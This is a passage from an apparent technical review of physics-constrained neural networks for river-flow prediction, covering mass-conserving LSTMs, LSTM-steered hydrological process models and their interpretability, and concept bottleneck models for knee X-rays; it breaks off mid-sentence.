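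Suppose two stores hold 10 and 4 mm of water, and 6 mm of rain is split equally between them, with no transfer from one to the other. The stores rise to 13 and 7 mm. If the outflow fractions are 0.2 and 0.1, 2.6 mm leaves the first store and 0.7 mm leaves the second, 3.3 mm in all. The stores keep 10.4 and 6.3 mm, or 16.7 mm together. The outflow and the remaining water add up to 20 mm, the same as the initial 14 mm plus the rain. Different weights would change the fractions but not the total.

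Real basins also lose water that river gauges don't measure, mainly through evaporation, plants and seepage into deep ground. The network accounts for these losses with a store, called a "trash cell" by its developers, whose outflow is not counted as river flow. The water budget therefore always balances, but it includes a loss that nobody has measured. The network has no equivalent for unmeasured gains, such as a spring fed by rain that fell outside the basin.

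### What a reader can follow in the account

The network computes its answer from the stores and flows, which are in millimetres. In the example, 2.6 of the 3.3 mm came from the first store and 0.7 mm from the second. This explanation is faithful because the network added those two numbers to get 3.3.

The fractions are harder to explain, because the network computes them from temperature, radiation, basin properties and the current stores using trained weights that are as opaque as in any other network. A reader can see that a fifth of the first store drained today, but not why. The number of fractions makes this harder still, since the versions tested on many rivers have 64 stores, which gives R(t) 64 × 64 = 4,096 transfer fractions for every day.

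Mass conservation does not determine what each store in the network represents, so researchers have to check afterwards whether a store behaves like snow, soil or groundwater. Hoedt and colleagues did this for snow in one basin. The sum of four stores closely followed the snow estimated by an established snow model, although the training data contained no snow measurements. The correlation was at least 0.91 according to their text, but at least 0.8 according to the figure caption. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one basin and relies on a model's estimate instead of measured snow. Earlier work had also found cells that track snow in ordinary LSTMs, but the conservation constraint gives the stores a physical unit, so they can be read as amounts of water.

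Hydrologists also usually average the predictions of several networks trained from different random starting weights. The average still conserves water, but each network has its own stores, and store 12 in one may not correspond to store 12 in another, so fully explaining an average of eight networks requires eight separate water accounts.

### First results

Hoedt and colleagues compared networks with and without the mass-conservation constraint on 447 basins, averaging ten mass-conserving networks. The constraint lowered the median efficiency by about 0.02, from 0.763 to 0.744. The best of ten versions of process models reached 0.676. On the highest 2% of flows, both networks predicted too little water, but the constraint slightly reduced the median shortfall, from 15.7% to 14.7%.

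An earlier workshop paper by Nearing, Kratzert and colleagues (2020), *A Deep Learning Architecture for Conservative Dynamical Systems*, reports the same biases for high, low and overall flow, so the two papers probably draw on the same runs and count as one piece of evidence. Nearing and colleagues add that their version contained an ordinary LSTM alongside the water stores. This LSTM fed information to the gates but held no water, so the network could store other information without violating mass conservation.

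The constraint was much more useful on problems where the data obey the law exactly. In one test, the networks had to add two marked numbers in a list of 100. When Hoedt and colleagues lengthened the list to 1,000, the mass-conserving network had a mean squared error of 0.009, compared with 0.727 for the LSTM. For simulated pendulums slowed by friction, where the conserved quantity is energy, the errors were 0.01 and 0.07 respectively. Unlike rainfall records, the inputs in these tests contain no measurement errors.

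### Two rainfall records that disagree

The hydrologist Keith Beven suggested in 2020 that this difference might explain why LSTMs outperform process models. If measured rain and measured flow do not balance, a model that must balance them is at a disadvantage, while an unconstrained network can learn to correct for the errors. Frame, Kratzert and colleagues tested this on 530 basins in *On strictly enforced mass conservation constraints for modelling the Rainfall-Runoff process* (2023), using two rainfall datasets, Daymet and NLDAS. Their long-term totals differ, with Daymet showing more rain in many wet eastern basins, so at least one dataset must be wrong.

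They compared an LSTM, a mass-conserving LSTM and the Sacramento Soil Moisture Accounting model, a process model that also conserves water. They trained both networks on all the basins together, using data from October 1999 to September 2008, and fitted the Sacramento model to each basin separately. They tested the models on the preceding ten years and averaged eight versions of each.

The comparison between the networks is fairly good. Both used the same weather data, basin properties and training schedule. The LSTM had 128 cells and the mass-conserving network had 64, a size that had worked better for it in earlier tests. Kratzert had led earlier work on LSTMs for rivers, so there is little reason to suspect that the LSTM baseline was neglected.

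| Measure | Rainfall data | LSTM | Mass-conserving LSTM | Sacramento model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency | Daymet | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Median Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency | NLDAS | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Median Kling-Gupta efficiency | Daymet | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Median Kling-Gupta efficiency | NLDAS | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Pooled mutual information with observed flow | Daymet | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
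| Pooled mutual information with observed flow | NLDAS | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.34 |

The Kling-Gupta efficiency combines a model's correlation with the observed flow, its error in average flow and its error in variability. A perfect score is again 1. Mutual information measures how much a prediction narrows down the observed flow, and is zero if the two are unrelated.

The law lowered the median efficiencies by 0.01 or not at all, which is within the reported margins of error. With Daymet, the LSTM had the higher Kling-Gupta score in 323 basins and the mass-conserving network in 208. With NLDAS, the mass-conserving network had the higher score in 282 basins and the LSTM in 249. (The counts for each dataset add up to 531, so they apparently include a basin left out of the other results.) The LSTM scored higher on mutual information with both datasets. In a second experiment, the networks were trained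 on 1981–1995 and tested on 1996–2014. Their median Nash-Sutcliffe efficiencies were both 0.74 with Daymet, while with NLDAS the LSTM reached 0.71 and the mass-conserving network 0.72.

Frame and colleagues conclude that enforcing mass conservation generally harms prediction. This claim is stronger than their evidence supports, because the result depends on which performance measure and rainfall data are used.

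### How a true law can cost accuracy

The law holds for the water in a basin, but the network applies it to the recorded rain. Suppose a storm drops 50 mm on a basin and the record shows only 30 mm. The stores contain another 5 mm that could drain that day, and the river carries 38 mm. A mass-conserving network can predict at most 35 mm, however well it is trained. An LSTM can learn that the record tends to be too low in basins of this kind and predict 38 mm. Water from an unmeasured spring causes the same problem.

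Too much recorded rain is easier to handle, because the network can send the excess to the trash cell. This may be why the mass-conserving network did well with Daymet. The Sacramento model predicted far too much flow in the eastern United States when it used Daymet, so Frame and colleagues concluded that Daymet probably overestimates rain there. Yet both networks scored higher with Daymet than with NLDAS, while the Sacramento model scored lower. Daymet seems to contain more information about river flow despite its errors, and the networks could use it.

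That comparison is the main evidence that conservation explains little of the process model's poor performance. The Sacramento model and the mass-conserving network both have to conserve water, but only the network adjusted to the biased rain. Frame and colleagues attribute the difference to the process model's other equations, which prescribe how water moves between its stores.

In the table, the LSTM's median efficiency with Daymet is 0.12 above the Sacramento model's, and removing the constraint accounts for 0.01 of that, about a twelfth. With NLDAS it accounts for none of the 0.07 difference. It accounts for a larger share of the difference in mutual information, roughly two-fifths (0.03 of 0.07 with Daymet and 0.02 of 0.05 with NLDAS). The abstract's phrase "only a small fraction" is therefore right for the efficiencies but not for mutual information. These shares may be too high, because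 the two networks differ in more than the constraint, and Frame and colleagues treat the gap between them as an upper bound on its effect.

If the constraint hurts performance because the network cannot add water missing from the rainfall data, it should hurt least with Daymet, which has the higher rainfall totals. But in the basin-by-basin comparison, the constrained network did worse with Daymet than with NLDAS. The experiment shows that the constraint reduces performance only slightly, but it does not establish that mismeasured rain is the cause.

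Some uses require mass conservation no matter how much it reduces performance. In a climate simulation that runs for many years, small losses of water in each basin would accumulate until the simulated water cycle was useless.

### Does a constraint have to lose information?

Frame and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect the unconstrained network to do best. They propose that the input data contain the most information about the observed flow, followed in a fixed order by the predictions of the LSTM, the mass-conserving network and the Sacramento model.

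The first part of this order is a theorem. According to the data processing inequality, no calculation performed on a set of inputs can contain more information about the river than the inputs do. If X is the input data, Q the observed flow and f(X) any model's prediction, then

I(Q; f(X)) ≤ I(Q; X)

where I stands for mutual information. The inequality applies to each model separately. It would rank one model below another only if the second model's predictions were the first one's input, and the mass-conserving network does not receive the LSTM's predictions.

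A network constrained to conserve mass can provide more information about a river than an unconstrained one. Suppose the river is equally likely to be high or low tomorrow, today's snowmelt determines which, and the inputs include both snowmelt and wind. The inputs then contain one bit of information about the river, enough to tell whether it will be high or low. An unconstrained network trained on a few weeks when strong winds happened to coincide with high flow might base its predictions on wind, which carries no information about the river in the long run. A constrained network, which has to account for the water, might rely on snowmelt and provide the full bit. This is consistent with the theorem, because neither network provides more information than the inputs contain.

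Frame and colleagues call the lower part of their order a hypothesis. They consider it likely because a constraint can only shrink the set of functions that a network can represent. But a constraint can still improve predictions when data are scarce, as even the wrong rule y = ax did with 100 examples.

The mass-conserving network can also predict flows that a trained LSTM cannot. Each LSTM cell passes on a number between −1 and 1, and the linear final layer has fixed weights, so the LSTM's predictions have an upper limit. The mass-conserving network has no such limit, since more rain can always produce more outflow.

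The measured information followed the proposed order with both rainfall datasets. The networks were trained on nine years of data from 531 basins, almost 4,800 basin-years, so the result may not hold for smaller training sets.

### Floods larger than any in training

A physical law seems most likely to help with extreme floods, because a network has few or no examples of them to learn from. Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Deep learning rainfall-runoff predictions of extreme events*, using 498 basins and NLDAS rainfall data. For each basin, they estimated the return period of every year's highest flow. A flow with a five-year return period has a one-in-five chance of being equalled or exceeded in any given year. They trained the models only on years whose highest flow had a return period of five years or less, and tested them on years with rarer floods.

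They also included the United States National Water Model, a process model that the government runs for the whole country. They could not refit it, and its calibration data had not excluded large floods, which gave it an advantage. The table compares this test with an ordinary one, in which the researchers trained on 1981–1995 and tested on all years from 1996 to 2014.

| Test | Measure (median) | LSTM | Mass-conserving LSTM | Sacramento model | National Water Model |
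|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All years | Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| All years | Bias on highest 2% of flows | −7.2% | −13.1% | −15.6% | −13.0% |
| Years with rare floods | Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Years with rare floods | Bias on highest 2% of flows | −17.4% | −24.1% | −31.1% | −20.4% |

In years with rare floods, the constraint lowered the median efficiency by 0.04 and the Kling-Gupta efficiency from 0.77 to 0.71. The mass-conserving network also underestimated the highest flows by more than the unconstrained network did. All the efficiencies are higher than in the ordinary test because flow varies more in wet years, which makes a good score easier to obtain. Only comparisons within a row are therefore informative.

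The result surprised Frame and colleagues, who had expected the law to help with unusually large storms. An LSTM can fail to account for some of the water from such a storm, while a mass-conserving network has to store it or release it. But the network can also satisfy the law by keeping the water in storage or sending it to the trash cell, so the law does not guarantee that a large storm will produce a large predicted flood. Rainfall records that miss part of a storm would make the predictions worse, though the study did not test for this.

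Hoedt and colleagues had reported that the mass-conserving network had a small advantage on high flows. Frame and colleagues also found that it had the smaller bias, −16.8% against −18.0% for the LSTM, when they tested on 1989–1999, roughly the same years as the earlier study. On 1996–2014, however, the LSTM was clearly better. Because the better network depends on the test years, these results give little reason to prefer either design for flood forecasting.

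### Short records from single rivers

The studies described so far trained each network on hundreds of rivers at once. In *Role of the water balance constraint in the long short-term memory network*, Li and Zhao (2024) trained separate networks for each of 531 basins and varied the length of the record from 1 to 15 years. They gave both designs almost the same number of weights and repeated every run with ten random starting points. They compared the networks with EXP-HYDRO, a simple process model with one store for snow and one for the rest of the basin.

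| Years of training data | LSTM | Mass-conserving LSTM | EXP-HYDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.034 | 0.457 | 0.530 |
| 3 | 0.493 | 0.580 | 0.605 |
| 6 | 0.606 | 0.633 | 0.626 |
| 9 | 0.649 | 0.660 | 0.624 |
| 15 | 0.676 | 0.679 | 0.631 |

The figures are median Kling-Gupta efficiencies on the same 15 test years. Building in the law raised the score by more than 0.4 with one year of data but made almost no difference with 15 years. The process model, which has the most rules, was the best of the three with one or three years of data and the worst with nine or more. This pattern, which KBANN also showed on splice junctions, contradicts a fixed ranking of models in which every added constraint loses information.

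The law also made training more reliable. With three years of data, the mass-conserving network's scores varied less between random starting points in 450 of the 531 basins.

In a further experiment, Li and Zhao trained the models on six of each basin's driest years and tested them on wet ones. The mass-conserving network scored 0.515, the LSTM 0.446 and EXP-HYDRO 0.590. The constraint helped in 318 of 475 basins. This seems to conflict with the flood study, where the constraint hurt performance in conditions wetter than those in training. The difference is most likely due to the amount of training data. An LSTM trained on 498 basins has examples of many kinds of storm, while one trained on six dry years from a single river has very few.

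An anonymous referee of *Role of the water balance constraint in the long short-term memory network* objected that LSTMs need training data from many basins to predict river flow well, so the single-basin LSTMs used as the baseline were probably poor and may have made the constraint look better. The referee also asked whether other training settings would have changed the outcome. A reworked version, *Robustness of the long short-term memory network in rainfall-runoff prediction* (2024), again found that the benefit shrank as training data increased, but its authors have since withdrawn it.

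Despite the objection, the comparison is still valid for someone who has only one river's records. But American forecasters can add data from hundreds of other basins for free. Li and Zhao did not test whether the law would still help an LSTM trained with that extra data and applied to a river with a one-year record.

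## A complete scientific model of a river basin steered by a network

In the mass-conserving LSTM, training determines what the stores of water represent. Another kind of hybrid keeps a whole process model, with separate stores for snow, soil water and groundwater, and uses a network only to adjust the numbers in its equations from day to day. A forecaster who asks why a river is rising should be able to look up how much water came from each store. In tests on British rivers, such hybrids were almost as accurate as an ordinary LSTM. But a hybrid with deliberately absurd equations was nearly as accurate, which makes it doubtful that the names of the stores describe what they do.

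### How the network sets the parameters

A process model treats a basin as a set of connected stores. With a single store, the water balance is

dS/dt = P − E − Q, where Q = S/k

Here S is the water in the store, P is precipitation, E is the water lost through evaporation and plants (evapotranspiration), and Q is the flow into the river. The parameter k, measured in days, sets how slowly the store drains. A store holding 100 mm releases 5 mm a day if k is 20, and 10 mm a day if k is 10. Larger models connect several stores, each with its own parameters, so the outflow of one becomes the inflow of another.

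Hydrologists traditionally fit one value of each parameter to a basin's records and keep it. In the hybrid, an LSTM reads the weather and the basin's fixed properties and produces a new value for each parameter every day. Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2024), in *To bucket or not to bucket*, keep these values within realistic limits by converting the LSTM's raw output o as follows:

k = k_min + (k_max − k_min) × 1/(1 + e^(−o))

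In their single-store model, k can range from 1 to 500 days. A raw output of −3 therefore gives 1 + 499 × 0.047, or about 25 days. They found that without such limits, training did not produce a working hydrological model.

Nobody can measure the right value of k for a given day, so training has to rely on the measured river flow. If L is the error in the predicted flow and w is one of the network's weights, the effect of w on a single day's error is

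∂L/∂w = ∂L/∂Q × ∂Q/∂k × ∂k/∂w

The last factor comes from backpropagation through the LSTM, and the middle one comes from differentiating the hydrologists' equation, Q = S/k, which gives −S/k². With 100 mm in the store and k at 20 days, that is −0.25, so lowering k by one day raises the flow by about 0.25 mm. If the model predicted 5 mm and the gauge recorded 6 mm, training changes the weights so that k is lower under similar conditions. Water released today is missing from the store tomorrow, so the full calculation includes the effects on later days. Software can compute all these derivatives automatically.

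The water balance is a hard constraint, because no parameter values can create water. The rest of the scientists' knowledge is enforced less strictly. For example, the model's groundwater drains slowly only to the extent that the limits on the parameters require it.

### Near-LSTM accuracy with readable stores

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2022) proposed this design in *Differentiable, learnable, regionalized process-based models with multiphysical outputs* to get both accuracy and physical explanations. They started from HBV, a simple process model that tracks snow, the liquid water in it, soil water, and an upper and a lower underground store. HBV calculates river flow as the sum of fast flow, slower flow from the upper store, and baseflow, the steady supply from the lower store.

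In HBV, the share of rain and snowmelt that passes through the soil towards the river is (S/F)^β, capped at 1, where S is the soil water and F is the amount the soil can hold. If the soil is half full, half the incoming water passes through when β is 1, but only an eighth when β is 3. The original model keeps β constant. Feng and colleagues let the network change it every day, along with γ, a similar exponent they added to the equation for evapotranspiration. They kept the other parameters constant within each basin.

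They trained the models on 671 United States basins from 1980 to 1995 and tested them on the following 15 years. The table gives the results with NLDAS weather data.

| Model | Median Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency | Correlation with estimated baseflow share | Median correlation with estimated evapotranspiration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original HBV, constant parameters set by a network | 0.628 | 0.621 | 0.788 |
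| Altered HBV, constant parameters | 0.694 | 0.729 | 0.787 |
| Altered HBV, β changes daily | 0.711 | 0.692 | 0.790 |
| Altered HBV, γ changes daily | 0.712 | 0.726 | 0.833 |
| Altered HBV, both change daily | 0.715 | 0.745 | 0.848 |
| LSTM | 0.72 | – | – |

With Daymet weather data, the hybrid reached 0.732 and the LSTM 0.748, a gap of 0.016. With the other dataset, the gap was less than 0.01. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the equations, because the LSTM also received solar radiation, vapour pressure and day length, which HBV cannot use. These extra inputs may explain some of the LSTM's small lead.

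In return, the hybrid produces daily figures for snow, soil water, groundwater and evapotranspiration, although it was trained only on river flow. Feng and colleagues checked two of these outputs against outside estimates, as the last two columns show. Both estimates are indirect. Analysts calculate the baseflow share from the river's flow record, so Feng and colleagues do not find the agreement surprising. The evapotranspiration figures come from a formula applied to satellite and weather data.

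The daily parameters can also be informative. The network set β highest in October and lowest in March or April, so the same soil moisture produced more runoff at the end of winter. Feng and colleagues suggest that a basin with plenty of deep groundwater turns more of its rain into runoff, and that the network was making up for the lack of this process in HBV. Alternatively, β may reflect vegetation, which holds back more water in the warm season.

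They also warn against letting too many parameters change daily. An LSTM is so flexible that it could then predict well with almost any equations, and the hybrid might in effect become an ordinary LSTM. In their own models, daily changes raised the median efficiency by only about 0.02, so most of the accuracy did not depend on them.

### A single bucket and a nonsensical model

Acuña Espinoza and colleagues investigated that danger by letting an LSTM change every parameter of three very different process models each day. The plausible model, the Simple Hydrological Model, is closely related to HBV and has eight parameters. It has stores for snow, soil water, fast flow, interflow (which drains at an intermediate speed) and baseflow.

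The bucket model has only one store and two parameters, k and a factor that scales evapotranspiration. The nonsense model sends water through the ground in the wrong order. Rain first enters the baseflow store, then moves up through the interflow store into the soil, and then reaches the river.

If the equations contributed useful knowledge, the plausible hybrid should have been the most accurate. In *When physics gets in the way*, Álvarez Chaves, Acuña Espinoza and colleagues (2026) retrained all the models with an updated procedure and tested them on 671 basins in Great Britain. They report the following median Nash-Sutcliffe efficiencies.

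| Process model | With constant parameters | Steered by an LSTM | Shortfall from the plain LSTM (0.865) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 0.747 | 0.839 | 0.026 |
| Bucket | 0.582 | 0.852 | 0.013 |
| Nonsense | 0.511 | 0.801 | 0.064 |

No hybrid beat the plain LSTM overall, and the bucket hybrid came closest. Steering improved the plausible model by 0.09 and the other two by between 0.27 and 0.29, so the network made up most of the difference between good and bad equations. The nonsense hybrid was still the least accurate. In the 2024 study, training pushed some of that hybrid's parameters to the edge of their permitted ranges, so wider ranges might have raised its score.

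The plain LSTM was a sound baseline. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues first checked theirs against a published benchmark for British rivers, and it scored 0.87, compared with 0.88 for the benchmark, which averaged several networks. In both studies, the LSTM had 64 hidden states whether it worked alone or steered a process model. The 2024 results on 669 basins were almost the same as the later ones, with medians of 0.87 for the LSTM, 0.86 for the bucket hybrid, 0.84 for the plausible hybrid and 0.80 for the nonsense hybrid. But the two studies come from overlapping teams and use the same rivers, so neither independently confirms the other.

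Reservoirs and water transfers might have put the process models at a disadvantage, because the models' equations leave them out. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on 60 basins that had little human influence and were large enough for daily data to capture changes in flow. The LSTM and the bucket hybrid both scored 0.88, the plausible hybrid 0.87 and the nonsense hybrid 0.82. Even on these rivers, the plausible equations brought no improvement over the LSTM, though they lowered the score by only 0.01.

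Medians also don't show the worst cases. Across the 669 basins, the plausible hybrid had an efficiency below zero in 44 and the LSTM in three. Most of the 44 were also among the worst basins for the plausible model without a network. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues suspect errors in the weather data, which a model that conserves water cannot correct. This is probably not the whole explanation, because the bucket hybrid also conserves water, but in the 2026 results it scored much closer to the LSTM than the plausible hybrid did on a summary measure covering all basins. The bucket hybrid's adjustable evapotranspiration may have helped, since it lets the network change how much water leaves the basin before reaching the river.

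The experiments show that good flow predictions do not prove that a hybrid's equations are right. In 60% of the basins in the 2024 study, the nonsense hybrid predicted flow better than the plausible model with constant parameters.

Checking the stores against outside data is not much better at telling the models apart. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues compared each model's stored water with soil moisture from ERA5-Land, a reconstruction of past land conditions. The median correlation was 0.86 for the plausible hybrid, 0.85 for the nonsense hybrid and 0.82 for the bucket. Soil moisture depends heavily on rain and evapotranspiration, which all three models receive as inputs, so almost any store that fills and drains will follow it fairly well. Feng and colleagues' correlations are open to the same doubt.

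### Measuring how much the network compensates

Since accuracy could not distinguish good equations from bad ones, Álvarez Chaves and colleagues looked at the network. If the equations describe the basin correctly, constant parameters should be enough, and the network should have little to do. If the equations are wrong, the network has to keep changing the parameters to make the predicted flow match the measurements.

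Álvarez Chaves and colleagues measure this activity by entropy, which is larger when a quantity varies more widely:

H = −∫ p(x) log p(x) dx

Here p(x) is the probability density of x. If a quantity is spread evenly over an interval of width w, its entropy is the natural logarithm of w. The entropy is 0 for a width of 1, −2.3 for a width of 0.1 and −4.6 for a width of 0.01. Entropy is measured in nats, and a lower value means less variation.

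They first used the entropy of the daily parameters, but this was misleading for models with different numbers of parameters, because adding a parameter that barely changes lowers the total. They measured the joint entropy of the LSTM's hidden states instead. These states are numbers between −1 and 1 that the LSTM computes each day, and a final layer calculates the parameters from them. Their joint entropy can be compared across networks as long as every network has the same number of hidden states.

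They tried the measure on artificial rivers whose true equations they knew. The flow came from a single store with outflow S^β/k, where β was 1.2 and k was 24. A hybrid with the correct equations recovered both values and kept them nearly constant. Hybrids with wrong equations also predicted the flow almost perfectly, but only because the network continually changed k, raising it when flow was low and lowering it when flow was high. The hybrids' hidden states had lower entropy than a plain LSTM's when the equations were right and higher entropy when they were wrong.

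On the British rivers, the median entropies were as follows.

| Model | Median entropy of hidden states (nats) | Median Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Plain LSTM | −151.2 | 0.865 |
| Nonsense hybrid | −128.2 | 0.801 |
| Plausible hybrid | −113.1 | 0.839 |
| Bucket hybrid | −111.0 | 0.852 |

The plain LSTM had the lowest entropy in 91% of the basins. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues conclude that the equations generally made prediction harder and that the hybrids performed well because the network compensated for them.

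The ranking of the three hybrids is harder to interpret. Lower entropy went with lower accuracy, and the nonsense equations apparently required the least compensation. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues explain that the network can easily turn a wrong but flexible set of equations into something useful, while it has to correct a rigid set constantly. Low entropy can therefore mean either that the equations suit the river or that the network can easily get around them. Finding out which requires inspecting the parameters and stores.

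The measure also has a weaker basis on real rivers than on artificial ones. In the artificial test, all the models predicted equally well from data without noise. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues acknowledge that the models did not predict equally well on the British rivers, so a difference in entropy there may partly reflect how well each network learned its task. The networks also use their hidden states for different purposes, since the plain LSTM computes a flow and the hybrids compute between two and eight parameters.

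A related experiment put the scientists' knowledge in the input instead of the structure. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues ran each process model with constant parameters and gave its predicted flow and stored water to an LSTM as extra inputs. Accuracy came close to the plain LSTM's but did not exceed it. The nonsense model's outputs lowered the LSTM's entropy in nearly 80% of the basins, more consistently than the plausible model's did. The outputs were therefore useful for some reason other than describing the basin correctly.

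### What happened to the stores in one basin

Álvarez Chaves and colleagues traced what the network did in basin 73014, where all three hybrids predicted flow about equally well and the nonsense hybrid had the lowest entropy. With constant parameters, the nonsense model passes water through three stores in a row, which smooths and delays the response to rain too much. The network undid most of this excess smoothing and delay.

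The clearest change was in the soil store, which sends any additional water straight to the river when it is full. The network can change the store's capacity every day, and it kept the capacity close to the amount of water already there. The capacity averaged 83.5 mm in the hybrid, compared with a constant 398.6 mm in the model without the network. Suppose the store contains 80 mm of water and another 6 mm arrives. If the capacity that day is also 80 mm, all 6 mm goes to the river at once. With a capacity of 398.6 mm, the store would be only a fifth full and would keep most of the 6 mm.

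The network also adjusted the baseflow store so that its level hardly changed, so it no longer held water back as a slow groundwater store would. In effect, the three stores became a single store with a short delay, much like the bucket model. The mass-conservation constraint still held because no water was lost, even though the store called "soil" now acted as a channel to the river.

The same thing happened, less drastically, to the plausible model. The network stopped using the model's baseflow store and sent most of the water through the fast-flow store. This model had already predicted the river well with constant parameters, and steering improved its predictions only slightly. The predicted flow looked much the same before and after steering, so nobody comparing the two graphs would have noticed that the water was taking a different route through the model.

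The log of such a hybrid still records the model's own calculations accurately. If it shows that 6 mm passed through the soil store, the predicted flow included those 6 mm. But a water manager would take the entry to describe the actual soil, and in this basin that would be wrong. *Physics-constrained or physics-ignored* (Guthke, Álvarez Chaves and colleagues, 2026) calls it "risky at best" to claim that a hybrid is interpretable because of the equations its designers prescribed.

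### Objections and remaining advantages

Georgios Blougouras and Shijie Jiang, who refereed the 2026 paper for the journal, objected to its framing because hydrologists usually add a network to improve a process model, not equations to improve a network. By that standard all three hybrids succeeded, since each was much more accurate than the same equations with constant parameters. This is a fair point about the purpose of the design, but the gain in accuracy does not restore the meaning of the stores, which a hydrologist who wants a better version of a familiar model presumably wants to keep.

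The referees also objected to judging equations by river flow alone. Many hydrologists would accept equal or slightly lower accuracy in exchange for a realistic account of soil moisture or evapotranspiration. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues had also concluded that the remaining advantage of hybrids was that they give access to such unmeasured quantities.

There is some evidence for this advantage. The soil store in the plausible hybrid had a median correlation of 0.96 with the same store in the process model without a network, so the two usually rose and fell together. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, though, so it would remain high even if the network had greatly changed the amount of water in the store. Lees and colleagues had earlier shown that an LSTM can also provide soil moisture. They trained a small additional model to estimate it from the LSTM's internal memory, and its estimates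 had a median correlation of 0.90 with ERA5-Land, compared with 0.86 for the plausible hybrid. Their method needs some soil-moisture data for training and the hybrid doesn't, so the hybrid is most useful for quantities that nobody has measured.

A third objection concerned equifinality, the hydrologists' term for when many combinations of parameters can produce the same river flow. Blougouras and Jiang doubted that low entropy shows the equations are realistic, because the network may just have found a convenient combination. In the published version, Álvarez Chaves and colleagues agree that low entropy doesn't prove the network followed the equations. This objection limits how far the measure can support a hybrid, but it doesn't affect the direct evidence from basin 73014.

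The plausible equations did help in a few basins. In eight of the 671, the plausible hybrid had the lowest entropy of the four models. In 11, all three hybrids had lower entropy than the plain LSTM. One of these was basin 5003, where the plausible hybrid had the lowest entropy and was also slightly more accurate than the other models. With so many basins, a few such results could arise by chance.

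Álvarez Chaves and colleagues still see value in hybrids, arguing that the way a network alters a model can teach hydrologists something. In one of their artificial tests, the process model contained an unnecessary threshold, and the network set it to zero, which recovered the true equations. In basin 73014, the altered model suggests that one store and a delay may describe the river well enough. A hydrologist could check this by fitting that simpler model with constant parameters. If it predicted well, its store would keep its meaning, because no network would be changing it.

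The results also come from rivers with plenty of data. The British networks were trained on about 17 years of records from hundreds of basins. Adding a process model could have quite a different effect when there is less data, as Li and Zhao's results for short records suggest. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues list the performance of hybrids on small datasets as an open question. For extreme events, *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model* (2025) reports that hybrids and LSTMs performed similarly.

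### Restricting what the network can change

If the network overrides the equations by changing their parameters, one remedy is to let it change fewer of them. Feng and colleagues recommend this and argue that some parameters, such as the rate at which groundwater drains, should stay constant. Their hybrid with only β changing daily scored 0.711, almost as high as the LSTM.

Álvarez Chaves and colleagues had less success with the same idea. They let the network change only β in the plausible model and kept the other seven parameters constant. This was slightly more accurate than keeping all eight constant, but less accurate than changing all eight daily. The entropy of the hidden states was also higher than in the full hybrid. They interpret this as the network using one parameter to correct the whole model. Keeping the other parameters constant protects the stores they control, but β can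 still take values that reflect errors elsewhere in the model more than the soil.

The two studies probably differ because Feng and colleagues' equations were more flexible to begin with. As Acuña Espinoza and colleagues point out, Feng's hybrid runs 16 copies of HBV side by side in each basin, which leaves less for daily parameter changes to correct. This also makes the model harder to interpret, because a reader has to follow 16 sets of stores.

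Acuña Espinoza and colleagues doubt that adding more equations solves the problem. An LSTM's memory cells and gates work much like buckets, so repeatedly adding buckets to a process model and letting their parameters respond to the weather would produce something very like an LSTM.

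## Clinicians' concepts as a required step in reading medical images

The stores in the river hybrids could lose their meaning because nothing in training tied the store called "soil" to the water in real soil. A concept bottleneck model learns named concepts from labelled examples and must predict them before it decides. This extra step reduced accuracy on photographs of birds but not on knee X-rays. A later audit found that the bird models' concept scores contained much information largely unrelated to the concepts.

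### From X-ray to findings to grade

Radiologists grade osteoarthritis of the knee, a disease in which the joint wears down, by looking for findings such as bone spurs and a narrowed space between the bones. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built a network that works in the same order:

ĉ = g(x), then ŷ = f(ĉ)

Here x is the X-ray, and g is an image network that outputs ten numbers ĉ, one for each finding. A small network f turns those numbers into a severity grade ŷ from 0 to 3. The experts contribute the list of findings and the labels on the training X-rays. Training determines how the findings combine into a grade. In some other hybrids, experts also write that step, as logical rules.

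The bottleneck is a hard constraint because f receives only the ten numbers. The link between each number and its finding is weaker, since the model learns it from examples and can get it wrong.

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training. In independent training, g learns to predict findings from X-rays, while f learns to predict grades from the findings that radiologists recorded. In sequential training, g learns first and f then learns from g's predictions, so f can adjust to the mistakes that g tends to make. In joint training, both learn together by minimising

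L_Y + λ × L_C

where L_Y is the error in the grade, L_C is the total error in the concepts and λ sets how much the concepts count. A small λ lets training change what the ten numbers stand for if that improves the grade. At λ = 0 the concept labels have no influence, and the result is an unconstrained network.

The knee data consisted of 36,369 X-rays. Koh and colleagues repeated the comparison on CUB, a public collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, using 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, as the concepts.

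| Model | Error in knee grade (root mean square) | Bird photographs misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Unconstrained network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Network that also learns the concepts but can bypass them | 0.425 | 16.2% |

On knee images, the sequential and joint models were slightly more accurate than the unconstrained network. On bird images, joint training was 2.4 percentage points less accurate than the unconstrained network, and the other two methods were more than 6 points less accurate.

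The unconstrained network had no concept labels, so the fairer comparison is with the network in the last row, which had the same labels as the bottleneck models. On knees, that network achieved most of the improvement (0.016 of 0.023), so the labels probably helped more than the bottleneck did. On birds, it was the most accurate model, and the joint bottleneck was 3.7 points less accurate.

On knees, the sequential model matched the unconstrained network with only about a quarter of the training data. Koh and colleagues offer a theoretical reason, for a simplified case in which all relationships are linear and the answer depends on the input only through the concepts. With a large training set, the independent bottleneck's avoidable error, as a fraction of the unconstrained model's, is at most

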